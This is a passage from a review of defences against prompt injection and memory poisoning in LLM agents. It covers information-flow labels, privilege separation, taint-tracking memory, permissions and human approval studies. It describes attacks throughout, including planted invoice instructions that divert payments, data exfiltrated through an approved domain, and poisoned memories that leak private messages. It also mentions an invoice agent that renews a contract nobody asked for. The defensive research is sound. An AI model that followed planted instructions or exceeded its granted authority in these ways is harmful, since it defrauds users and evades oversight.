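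Prudentia, an extension of FIDES, gives its planner the labels and rules so it can look for steps that won't need approval. It can ask the user to approve a single action or endorse a whole document. For an email with ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But that endorsement makes the whole email trusted, including any planted instruction the user overlooked.

In 2026, they tested four designs with GPT-5 on AgentDojo:

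| Agent | Completed without approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals across completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, asks about every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary, with labels and rules | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

With a strong planner, the rules no longer have to reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, and they can save the user many interruptions. With the weaker GPT-4o as the planner, however, Prudentia completed only 42.5% of tasks without asking for approval, fewer than FIDES's 50.3%. These tests contained no attacks, and the researchers assumed that users would approve legitimate requests and stop hostile ones.

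The extra planning also uses more computing power. With GPT-4o, FIDES cost 1.6 to 4.3 times as much per task as the ordinary agent with labels, and Prudentia about 4 to 10 times as much. Even so, no design averaged more than seven cents a task, and the researchers hadn't tried to reduce the cost.

Prudentia did even better on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on browsing agents. Planted text diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the website, but never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia also asked for no approvals and completed at least as many tasks. But the benchmark's only legitimate tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post. Unlike much of the clerk's work, neither depends on what strangers have written.

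### Passing only numbers and fixed choices

A planner can sometimes get the information it needs from a document without reading the text. FIDES can include a value's type in its label, so a policy can treat a yes-or-no answer differently from free text. A yes-or-no answer from a hostile document still gives the attacker some influence, but it can't contain an instruction.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) presents three agents built on this principle. The reader may pass the planner only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. It may pass several of these values together, but the designers limit how many a list can contain because a long enough series of numbers could encode text.

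The shopping agent turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance, and the planner uses the median scores. The calendar agent reduces a correspondent's emails to a list of time slots. The bug-fixing agent reduces a bug report to a category, the expected size of the fix, and some file and line numbers. A planner then proposes three plans from a clean copy of the code, and another model, which has read the report, picks one by number.

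| Agent | Tasks completed: undefended | Tasks completed: defended | Attacks: undefended | Attacks: defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The defence did not measurably reduce performance in shopping and scheduling, where a few numbers or time slots hold nearly everything the planner needs. The bug-fixing agent, however, succeeded about a third less often. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the explanations in real bug reports, which the planner can no longer read. They also needed considerable testing to find a suitable set of fields for that agent. Every design needs at least two models, which adds overhead.

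Separating planning from untrusted content guarantees that no injected instruction reaches the planner. It doesn't guarantee that the numbers taken from that content are true, so an invoice could still contain a false account number. For the clerk, a safer field would be a choice among accounts already on file, because the worst outcome would then be the selection of the wrong supplier. A new supplier's account wouldn't be on the list.

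### Six patterns and what they forbid

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) include these designs among the six patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern prevents the agent from doing some kinds of task. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

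| Pattern | What it forbids | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model never sees the results of the actions it selects | The model picks the wrong action from its fixed list |
| Plan-then-execute | Tool results can't change the list of actions | Planted text changes the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A model that reads one document has no harmful tools and can't affect how others are read | A document misrepresents itself |
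| Dual LLM | The planner never reads untrusted text, and the reader has no tools | The reader puts a false value in a variable |
| Code-then-execute | Untrusted text can't change the program | The program processes false data |
| Context-minimisation | The user's request doesn't stay in the context window when the model writes its answer | The request influences an earlier step, such as a database query |

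In the map-reduce example, which is close to the clerk's work, an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email the information to the accounts department. A separate model examines each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can craft a file that is wrongly counted as an invoice, but could achieve the same result by sending a fake invoice.

CaMeL follows the code-then-execute pattern. Context-minimisation addresses a different danger, that the user's request is itself hostile, perhaps because the user pasted it from a website. CaMeL and FIDES both trust the user's request, so they would also trust hostile text in it, including the prompts Microsoft found behind website buttons.

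### Privileges that drop with each document

A simpler approach is the rule of thumb that David C repeated, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it processes. FIDES could support such a rule, because its labels can list everyone who might have written a piece of data, and the join of two labels then includes the writers of both. If W is the set of possible writers of everything in the context window, and A(w) the set of actions that writer w may take, the agent may take only the actions in

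⋂ A(w), over all w in W

The assistant may take an action only if everyone who might have written what it has read has permission for that action. Suppose a clerk may prepare payments and read the ledger, while a supplier may only send documents to the office. Once the assistant has read both the clerk's request and the supplier's invoice, it may neither prepare payments nor read the ledger. The supplier then gains nothing by fooling the assistant, because the supplier could already do anything the assistant still can.

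Taken literally, the rule would stop an assistant from paying any invoice it had read. FIDES applies a rougher version with two labels, and its variables let an agent avoid the problem. If the planner never reads the invoice, the supplier has written none of its context window, so the planner keeps the clerk's privileges.

### The fence theorem

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (November 2026) proved what one version of this rule, called a fence, achieves against leaks. When the assistant first reads untrusted content, the fence permanently removes every tool that an injection could call. Suppose the assistant looks up a private account number and then reads an email to summarise it. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the number. The fence has already removed the web tool, so the attempt fails. The clerk still gets her summary,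 because summarising the email doesn't require that tool.

A ban on all disclosure would rule out useful agents, such as a calendar assistant that may send the user's availability to anyone who requests a meeting, including an attacker. Dongol therefore compares each agent with an imaginary reference agent, which has the same plan and controls but a model that never follows instructions in untrusted text. An agent is relatively secure if an attacker can use an injection to distinguish two values of the user's private data only when some message to the reference agent could also distinguish them. This standard permits an injection that makes the calendar assistant send the user's availability, since a genuine meeting request would get the same reply, but not one that makes it add a password-reset code.

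The theorem is that a fence makes every plan relatively secure. The proof depends on the real agent differing from the reference agent only in its injected calls. Controls outside the model deny each of these calls without any visible effect, so the attacker sees only what the reference agent would also have shown. The proof checker Isabelle verified the whole theory.

The theorem holds under several assumptions about the model and the attacker. Each injection causes a single tool call, and only to a tool that the fence removes. The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, which doesn't depend on a secret or on which calls have failed. The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. If the agent runs indefinitely, the model must eventually stop obeying injections.

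Other assumptions concern the surrounding software. A trusted planner must fix the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, and a trusted interpreter must carry it out. Every tool call and every untrusted read must pass through the controls, and the attacker must be unable to write to sources that the software trusts. Starting a new session must clear everything the model retained from untrusted text. Dongol notes that the last condition fails when an agent retrieves memories from earlier sessions, as the clerk's assistant does.

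The agent also has to give up its sending tool before it reads the email, because otherwise an injected call can go out while the tool is still available. Reading private records only after giving up the tool doesn't protect data the agent already holds, such as notes from an earlier session.

The theorem covers only leaks, so it doesn't rule out a diverted payment that reveals nothing. A fence that removed the payment tool would stop both injected and legitimate payments. Dongol's standard doesn't count this loss, because the reference agent loses the tool too, and by that standard an agent whose controls deny everything is trivially secure. The paper doesn't measure task success, but it describes the fence as FIDES's rule on actions with one label for the whole context window. The ordinary agent with rules in Costa and colleagues' tests, which worked in much the same way, completed 37.5%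 of the banking tasks, down from 98.8% without the rules. This gives a rough idea of how much such a fence could reduce task success.

### What planted text can still change

Summaries are the easiest output to corrupt, because the model that reads the untrusted text has to write them in its own words. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, an agent has to summarise several emails, and one of them contains an instruction to leave the summary empty. The planner then sends the empty summary to the right person by the right route, without breaking any rule. A supplier's letter could similarly make the clerk's assistant leave a warning out of a summary, and the clerk might approve a payment without seeing the warning. A stricter policy can block the assistant from sending anything that depends on untrusted text, but then it can't send summaries of outside documents.

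False values in permitted fields cause the same difficulty. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that a plan-then-execute defence reduced the success rate of planted false data only from 49.1% to 40.7%, since such data can succeed without changing the plan.

Information can also leak through a permitted choice. In one of Dongol's cases, a plan sends an outsider either a 1 or a 0, depending on how the reader answers a question. Both messages are harmless and pass CaMeL-style checks on their contents. But an injection can make the answer depend on the user's private notes, so the outsider learns something about them from the digit. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to prevent this, but Dongol leaves that mode to future work.

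All these guarantees depend on someone writing the right labels and policies. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that AgentDojo's attacks use, but an office has no list of the fields an attacker will use. It might mark the supplier ledger as trusted, overlooking that a colleague updates it from emailed forms. The interpreter would then enforce the rule on account numbers correctly and still pay the attacker.

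Some tasks can't be planned well before the assistant reads untrusted content. If the clerk tells her assistant to carry out whatever request is in a ticket, the planner can't write the steps until it has read the ticket. It can ask her to approve the ticket, or it can read the ticket and lose permission to act on it. If the component that reads tickets can pass the planner only fixed choices, the planner can also carry out the kinds of request that someone listed in advance. That may be enough for an office whose tickets are mostly alike.

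These designs can help most with the invoice from a new supplier by stopping the payment and showing the clerk where the account number came from. She can then phone the supplier on a number she found elsewhere. If the assistant has copied the account number into its notes without the label, the planner will treat it as trusted next month.

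## How can an agent's memory keep track of what it can trust?

Systems such as FIDES discard their labels when a run ends, but the assistant's notes remain. A note that came from a supplier's document then looks the same as one the clerk dictated.

Losing the label does more harm when the software loads notes into the system prompt. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out that defences designed for tool output no longer apply there. They tested an email assistant with four kinds of memory. The attacker sent one email, and the attack counted as successful if, much later, the assistant passed on to the attacker a message in which the user discussed a private matter, such as health or tax. Even after 100 harmless sessions, the attack succeeded 80% to 100% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% to 85% against GPT-5-mini, depending on the kind of memory.

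### Limiting what enters memory

A write gate is a check between the agent's decision to save something and the memory store. Torres and colleagues built one, called AM-Sentry, in three versions. The simplest asks a language model whether a candidate entry will be useful. In the middle version, the model gives the entry four scores between 0 and 1, and ordinary code combines them:

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × reliability

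vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The gate admits an entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1 and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so an instruction in such an email has a vulnerability of 0.8, and the gate rejects it. But a plain fact has a type score of 0, so its vulnerability is 0 wherever it came from. If the model rates a supplier's account number as essential for future work, the number's usefulness is at least 0.6, and the gate admits it whether it is true or false.

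In the strictest version, a model checks each entry against seven criteria, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour, whether its source is trustworthy and whether it contradicts other memories. This version rejects outright any entry that does badly on the first of these. A second model then checks for signs that the entry has manipulated the first model.

Torres and colleagues tested the gates on five agents and 16 attack scenarios. With GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the middle version still admitted at least 70% of the planted memories. The strictest version admitted an average of 15% with those two models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which handled the longer checklist poorly. When they added a second screen at retrieval, the whole attack succeeded less than 12% of the time with the three stronger models and 20% of the time with Llama.

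The gate reduced usefulness only slightly. In a simulated working week, one agent's scores for answering questions typically fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the attackers in these tests didn't know about the gate. Like many detectors, it uses a model to assess each entry, and detectors have often failed once attackers could adapt to them.

Das and colleagues tested simpler gates that don't judge content at all, and they did let the attacker adapt. For each defence, a language model revised the planted email for up to 40 rounds. These are their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a memory that searches past conversations. Task success is an average over seven kinds of task:

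| What the gate does | Attack success | Task success | What suffers most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 99% | – |
| Saves only the user's messages | 5% | 89% | Recalling the assistant's own earlier suggestions |
| Saves nothing after the assistant reads the inbox | 5% | 71% | Remembering anything from such a session |
| Cuts every entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Long entries |

Saving only the user's messages was a fairly effective defence that needed few resources. With another kind of memory, it raised success on two kinds of task by 42 percentage points, because the store contained less clutter. But a message from the user may contain someone else's words, as with the website buttons that Microsoft found. The clerk would also have to type in every account number she wanted the assistant to remember.

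After the assistant reads the inbox, the gate stops it from saving to memory for the rest of the session. If the clerk corrected an account number after the assistant had opened a supplier's email, the assistant wouldn't save the correction. The length limit wouldn't help her much either, since an account number fits into 80 characters.

### Labels that outlast the session

A memory system can instead store untrusted content with a permanent label. Das and colleagues tested a policy of this kind with two labels, clean and tainted, and four rules:

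1. A session starts clean. It becomes tainted when the agent reads from an untrusted source or retrieves a tainted entry.
2. A tainted session stays tainted until it ends.
3. Each entry permanently takes the label that the session has when the agent writes it.
4. In a tainted session, the software blocks every tool that sends data out.

They prove by contradiction that a planted memory can't cause the assistant to send anything. Suppose the assistant retrieves a planted entry m in a later session, m causes it to send data, and the software allows this. By rule 4, the later session must be clean. But the assistant wrote m after reading the attacker's text, so the earlier session was already tainted (rules 1 and 2), and m is tainted too (rule 3). Retrieving m therefore taints the later session (rule 1), and it stays tainted (rule 2). The later session can't be both clean and tainted, so the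 attack is impossible.

The same reasoning covers copies. If the assistant retrieves m and then writes a summary, the summary is tainted, and so is anything it writes after retrieving the summary. These rules don't require a record of which entry led to which, unlike the repair systems that trace those links.

In the clerk's case, the January session starts clean. The assistant opens the supplier's document, which taints the session, and saves the false account number with a tainted label. In February the clerk starts a new session and asks for the payment. Looking up the number taints this session too. If the operator has included payments among the restricted tools, the software then blocks the payment, even if nobody has noticed that the number is false.

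The software would also block payments to every genuine supplier whose details came from a document. It would block them even with an empty memory, because opening February's invoice also taints the session.

In the email tests, the attack success rate was 0% with both models and all four kinds of memory. For Gemini with the searchable memory, average task success fell from 99% to 71%, the same as with the gate that saves nothing after the assistant reads the inbox. But different tasks failed, because the gate made the assistant forget, while the labels let it remember but stopped it from replying to email it had read. Two of the seven kinds of task failed completely. A third kind also involves reading the inbox and sending a reply, so the average may understate the loss.

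The proof depends on the software detecting every untrusted read, every use of memory and every attempt to send data. If someone forgets to list a shared folder as an untrusted source, the software may label anything the assistant saves from it as clean. Das and colleagues also exclude cases in which the agent writes tainted content into a clean entry, as well as hidden leaks through the arguments of tool calls. Planted text can still change the answers the user reads, and it can block a legitimate email just by being among the entries the assistant retrieves, even though they describe their theorem as non-interference.

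### How quickly taint spreads

Session labels become less useful as the memory fills up, because nothing in the rules ever makes an entry clean again. Suppose that one session in five reads something untrusted, and that a fifth of the stored entries are already tainted. The searchable memory in the tests retrieved eight passages for each message. If it picks entries without regard to their labels, the chance that a session becomes tainted is

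1 − 0.8 × 0.8⁸ ≈ 87%

The first 0.8 is the chance that the session reads nothing untrusted, and 0.8⁸ is the chance that all eight entries are clean. About 87% of new entries would then be tainted too, making the next session even more likely to become tainted. Soon almost every session would be tainted, and the labels would no longer distinguish the clerk's instructions from a stranger's.

Real assistants don't retrieve memories at random, so one that mostly discusses the clerk's own plans might avoid untrusted content for longer. But an accounts assistant looks up suppliers all day, and most of what its memory holds about them came from their documents.

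Labelling each entry separately slows this spread, because a note of what the clerk said can still be labelled as trusted even if the assistant wrote it just after reading an invoice. But the software then has to decide what influenced each note, and it can get this wrong. For example, a document might persuade the assistant that a supplier is in financial trouble, and the assistant might write only "pay this supplier first". The software could miss the document's influence because the note contains none of its words.

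### Recording what each entry came from

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, propose a system that labels entries separately. Each entry has a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (from outside) and a list of parents, which are the earlier entries that were in the context window when the agent wrote it. Each parent p of an entry c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced c. The new entry takes the least trusted level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

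level(c) = max level(p), over all parents p with w(p, c) > τ

Ouyang and Hou prove that untrusted status then passes through any number of steps, as long as every link in the chain exceeds the threshold. This is because, at each step, the maximum makes the next entry untrusted if the current one is.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't cover the hard part, which is assigning the weights. The simplest method gives every parent a weight of 1. Labels then always pass from recorded parents to their descendants, but taint spreads almost as fast as with session labels.

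Another method uses a second language model to estimate each parent's influence. Ouyang and Hou calculated what would happen if the estimates started at 0.9 and shrank by 30% at each step, giving 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the label disappears at the fifth link because the estimate is too low. The system then treats the entry as trusted, which is its default when it finds no strong parent. A threshold that looks safe for a single summary can therefore fail when summaries are themselves summarized. Ouyang and Hou didn't measure how well a real model estimates influence.

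A stricter setting blocks any sensitive action based on an entry without recorded parents. This closes one gap, but a reminder the clerk dictates has no parents either, so she would have to confirm it again before the assistant could act on it.

### What a signature proves

MemLineage also signs every entry. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed that exact text and that nobody has changed it since. Someone who breaks into the memory store therefore can't relabel an untrusted entry as trusted without invalidating its signature. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead propose putting memory labels under a separate layer that works like an operating system and that the agent can't bypass.

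However, a valid signature doesn't show what the text was based on. Ouyang and Hou tested this with an agent that summarised an outside vendor's document and saved the summary, signed with the user's key. In the next session, the agent retrieved only the summary. A system that checked only signatures found the trusted user's signature and let the agent send the attacker's email. MemLineage blocked the email because its records linked the summary to the document.

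A signature also doesn't show that the text is true. The signature on the clerk's note would be genuine even though the account number was false. If an attacker had taken over the supplier's email account, the invoice itself might have a valid signature from the supplier. A perfect derivation record would lead the clerk back to that invoice, but she would still have to check whether the number was right.

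Most of the evidence for MemLineage comes from scripted tests without a real language model. In those tests, MemLineage stopped all three kinds of attack, whereas signatures alone stopped one. The tests with real models were small. In 20 trials with GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent carried out the attacker's action 25% of the time without a defence and never with MemLineage. The checks take less than a millisecond, so they add little delay.

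### Checking each detail of an action

Separate labels are most useful when the agent is about to act. Suppose the clerk's context window holds a trusted bill and an untrusted note from a stranger. A rule based on the whole window has to block every payment. MemLineage can instead check where each sensitive detail of the payment came from, such as the recipient and the amount. If the recipient came from the note but the bill names a different one, the system can use the recipient from the bill.

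Ouyang and Hou compared the two approaches on 13 actions that mixed trusted and untrusted material, including payments, emails and file access. The rule for the whole window allowed none of them. The detailed rule allowed or repaired nine, and neither approach let through a value the attacker had supplied. In their banking example, the system still refused to pay when all the evidence came from outside, as it does when the clerk deals with a new supplier.

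These repairs need a reliable source for the correct value. When the researchers connected the system to AgentDojo's banking tasks, they took the trusted values from the benchmark's own answers. They expect a real office to use something like a bank's invoice records or a list of verified contacts. The results therefore show what the system can do when it has a trusted record, which an office would still have to create.

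### Tracing influence after the event

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which reads the agent's logs after a run for signs that untrusted content affected a sensitive action. It saves its labels with the agent's memory and restores them in the next session. In April, it could help the clerk trace the February payment to the January document, but it couldn't have stopped the payment.

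When the agent has used a sensitive tool, NeuroTaint compares the content of the call with every untrusted source that could have reached it. It looks for a unique marker that it added to the source, then for shared strings of text, and then for similar meaning. To compare meanings, it turns each text into a list of numbers, e, and measures the angle between the two lists:

similarity = e(source) · e(call) / (‖e(source)‖ ‖e(call)‖)

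Texts with similar meanings usually score close to 1, even if they share few words. Because one planted sentence has little effect on the score of a long page, NeuroTaint also compares the page a few sentences at a time.

If all these comparisons fail, it checks whether the source influenced the decision even though none of the source's words appear in it. It replaces the source with a neutral placeholder and has a language model judge whether the agent would still have made the same call. This could catch the note about paying a supplier first. However, the result is only a model's judgement, and its confidence score isn't a calibrated probability.

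Cai and colleagues give no proofs about NeuroTaint, and they assume that the logs are complete and include the agent's reasoning. They tested it on 400 scenarios of their own, half of which contained a flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. It found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. A version of FIDES found 108 flows and raised 106 false alarms, mostly because it treats any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as a flow. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES, because its guarantees depend on that caution.

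NeuroTaint did worst with Mem0, a widely used memory system, missing three of ten flows. The misses there and elsewhere came mainly from repeated rewording, which preserved less of the source's meaning each time, and from delays between saving and reuse.

It also doesn't judge whether a flow is harmful. Paying a genuine invoice is a flow from an outside document to a payment, so an accounts office would get many correct but useless alerts. Cai and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, review the 203 flagged scenarios. It dismissed all 16 false alarms, but also eight of the real flows. A reviewer should block every real flow in the benchmark, so this test doesn't show how well the model would tell fraudulent invoices from ordinary ones.

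### Authority that rewording cannot raise

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) starts from three ways untrusted content can come to look trusted. The agent may summarise it in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat it, or several untrusted sources may seem to confirm one another. A defence based on checking the content itself can fail in all three cases. A defence that relies on records of what content was derived from can also fail if a link in those records is missing or names the trusted tool as the source.

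Louck's system therefore assigns authority by the channel through which information arrived. Content from the user or a trusted tool can justify an action, while the agent's own notes can only inform it. Outside content has no authority, and neither does anything derived from it, however the agent rewords it. The system allows an action based on such content only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant value, or if the user authorises that exact action. The authorisation works once and becomes invalid if the recipient or amount changes.

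Louck checked this design with a model checker, a program that examines every state a simplified system can reach. The system had three memory slots and at most two sessions, and in all 3,270 reachable states, no outside content caused an action without the required confirmation. When Louck removed the rule that fixes an entry's authority when it is written, the program found a violation. Louck also used the model checker to check that no single step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one, and argues by hand that this holds for any number of entries and sessions.

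The guarantee applies only to the rules of the simplified system. Those rules allow an action only if it meets the security condition, so it isn't surprising that no action violates the condition. Rewording an entry can't change its origin because the rules never use the wording to decide the origin. The check shows that the rules have no loophole of their own, but it assumes that the origin labels are correct.

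In a real agent, the software still has to identify which stored value led to a particular action. Louck acknowledges that this requires tracking individual values through the agent's work. One set of tests used text matching instead, which an attacker could evade. If the agent assembles a value from several fragments in its context window, the system may fail to detect where the value came from. MemLineage has the same problem with its weights. Marking the whole session as untrusted would avoid this problem but bring back the drawback of session labels.

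Louck's system nevertheless had strong test results. With eight models from six companies, planted memories led agents to take the attacker's action in 31% of runs without a defence and in none of 4,032 runs with the system. The agents completed 96% of the legitimate tasks with or without it. The system also blocked recreations of four published attacks, including the one Das and colleagues developed, in all 1,152 runs.

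The comparison with rival defences is weaker evidence, because Louck wrote simplified versions of them. The simplified version of derivation records let through 47% of attacks that disguised the content's origin. A stricter version refused every action with an inconclusive record, including legitimate ones. It stopped attacks based on summaries but failed 74% of the time when a trusted tool repeated the attacker's content.

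Confirmation from independent sources is the part of Louck's design that helps establish whether a value is true. The clerk can see from a label that the account number came from a document, but a matching number from the bank gives her a reason to believe it. The sources must be truly independent, so a supplier register that someone fills in from emailed forms doesn't count. In Louck's tests, compromising one source wasn't enough for an attack to succeed, but attacks succeeded 67% of the time when two independent sources were compromised. Requiring three sources restored the protection.

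Louck doesn't know how often two such sources exist for routine actions. In the tests, removing the confirmation option reduced task completion from 96% to 77%, so many useful actions depended on it. A new supplier's account number may not appear in any trusted record, and then the system has to ask the clerk.

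## How far do permissions, human approval and monitoring limit the damage?

Asking the clerk is a last resort, for when nothing else has settled whether a payment is safe. Other controls also assume that an attack will sometimes get through, and they limit what a hijacked agent can do. David C advises designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, so the clerk's office would consider what a thief could do with the tools its assistant has.

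### Limiting what the assistant can reach

The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the permissions its job requires. The clerk's assistant has to read invoices, look up suppliers and prepare payments, but it doesn't have to change suppliers' bank details. If it doesn't have permission to change them, a planted instruction can't make it put the attacker's account into the ledger, though it could still prepare a payment to the wrong account.

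Permissions often last longer than the task they were granted for. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, recommends credentials that expire quickly and work only for one task and system. While the assistant summarises the week's documents, its credential would let it read the folder but not prepare payments, so a hijack at that point couldn't divert money. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. Task-specific credentials help less during the payment run, when the assistant needs permission to prepare payments.

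If instructions in a document lead the assistant to run a hostile program, a sandbox, or isolated environment, can keep that program away from the clerk's other files. The sandbox doesn't prevent a diverted payment, because the assistant prepares payments through a tool it is allowed to use. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since someone has to configure each new capability.

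Limits on outgoing traffic restrict which addresses an agent can contact, so they could stop a hijacked assistant from sending the supplier list to an unknown server. But data can also leak through an approved address. In January 2026, Willison described how a security firm got Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to send files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's service, which was on the approved list.

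None of these controls can determine whether an account number is right, so it matters how much damage a mistake can do before anyone checks it. OpenAI suggests assessing the worst outcome an agent can complete before another independent decision is required. If the assistant can only prepare payments, the worst outcome is a bad draft, but if it can make 30 payments of up to $2,000 each before anyone looks, the worst outcome is a $60,000 loss.

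### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent collect private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. He considers external communication the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful.

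The trifecta concerns stolen data, but a diverted payment needn't reveal anything private. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrusted input
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
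- C: it can change something or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, Meta requires supervision by a person or another reliable check. The clerk's assistant reads invoices (A), uses the payment system (B) and prepares payments (C), so its ordinary work needs supervision.

The rule allows an agent to change configuration during a session if the change blocks the attacker's path. For example, an agent could search the web without access to internal systems, then permanently give up outside communication before gaining that access. Meta doesn't claim that the rule makes an agent safe. The agent can still make mistakes or give its user false information, and a person may approve a harmful action without reading the warning.

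### When the conditions are met in different sessions

Meta treats a new session as a fresh context window. That works for an agent without memory, but saved notes can carry an attack from one session to the next.

Suppose that in January the assistant can read suppliers' documents and save notes, but cannot access the ledger or the payment system. It has property A, and also C if saving a note counts as changing something. In February it opens the ledger and prepares payments without reading any outside documents, so it appears to have only B and C. Both sessions follow the rule, yet the assistant pays the attacker because it saved the false account number in January.

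Memory can also carry private data from one session to another. The assistant might save the office's bank balance in one session, then search the web in a later one with the balance in its context window. Willison makes this point about Claude's chat product, where memories of past conversations count as private data. In July 2026, he reported that a researcher had used a gap in the product's rules for opening links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

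The rule can be extended to cover memory:

A(n) holds if session n reads untrusted content or retrieves a note from a session where A held.

B(n) holds if session n opens private data or retrieves a note from a session where B held.

C needs no such extension, because it depends on the tools available in the current session. Under the extended rule, the February session has all three properties, so the clerk has to check the payment. The extended rule works much like Das and colleagues' session labels and has the same drawback. After a few months, the assistant could probably do little without supervision.

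### How well people supervise

Approval makes most sense for infrequent actions that are hard to reverse and would do serious harm if wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend it for actions such as deleting critical records. They want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. A hijacked agent might otherwise decide that no action needs it.

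Some products already require closer supervision when the risk is higher. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI designed its Operator agent to ask the user before taking actions with real-world consequences, require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and decline some high-risk tasks.

The evidence suggests that people often don't review permission requests carefully. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these prompts were probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.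 The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, hardly more than the classifier alone.

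The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default. But the differences are large, and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. A false account number on an ordinary invoice would be harder for a person to notice, and probably harder for a classifier to detect.

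Asking more often can make approval less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget, and compares a system that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates 500. Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose one system asks about everything, so that its tired user refuses 5% of the dangerous actions. Another asks seldom, and its user refuses 17% of the dangerous actions that reach them. The selective system stops more of them if it escalates at least

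0.05 / 0.17 ≈ 29%

of all dangerous actions. Even if it escalated all of them, the user would still approve 83%.

Many users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do, and some reports involved both.

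People also miss attacks when an agent's work looks plausible. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. Three of the nine scenarios attacked the agent's memory. When the only warning was a single notice at the start, just 8.6% of participants realized something was wrong. The share was 20.0% with a reminder beside every reply, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted participants when the output was suspicious.

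### What the approver needs to see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

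They tested four kinds of approval screen on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in all:

| What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

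Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. When the danger depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than a real reviewer would see, and people may pay less attention when attacks are rare.

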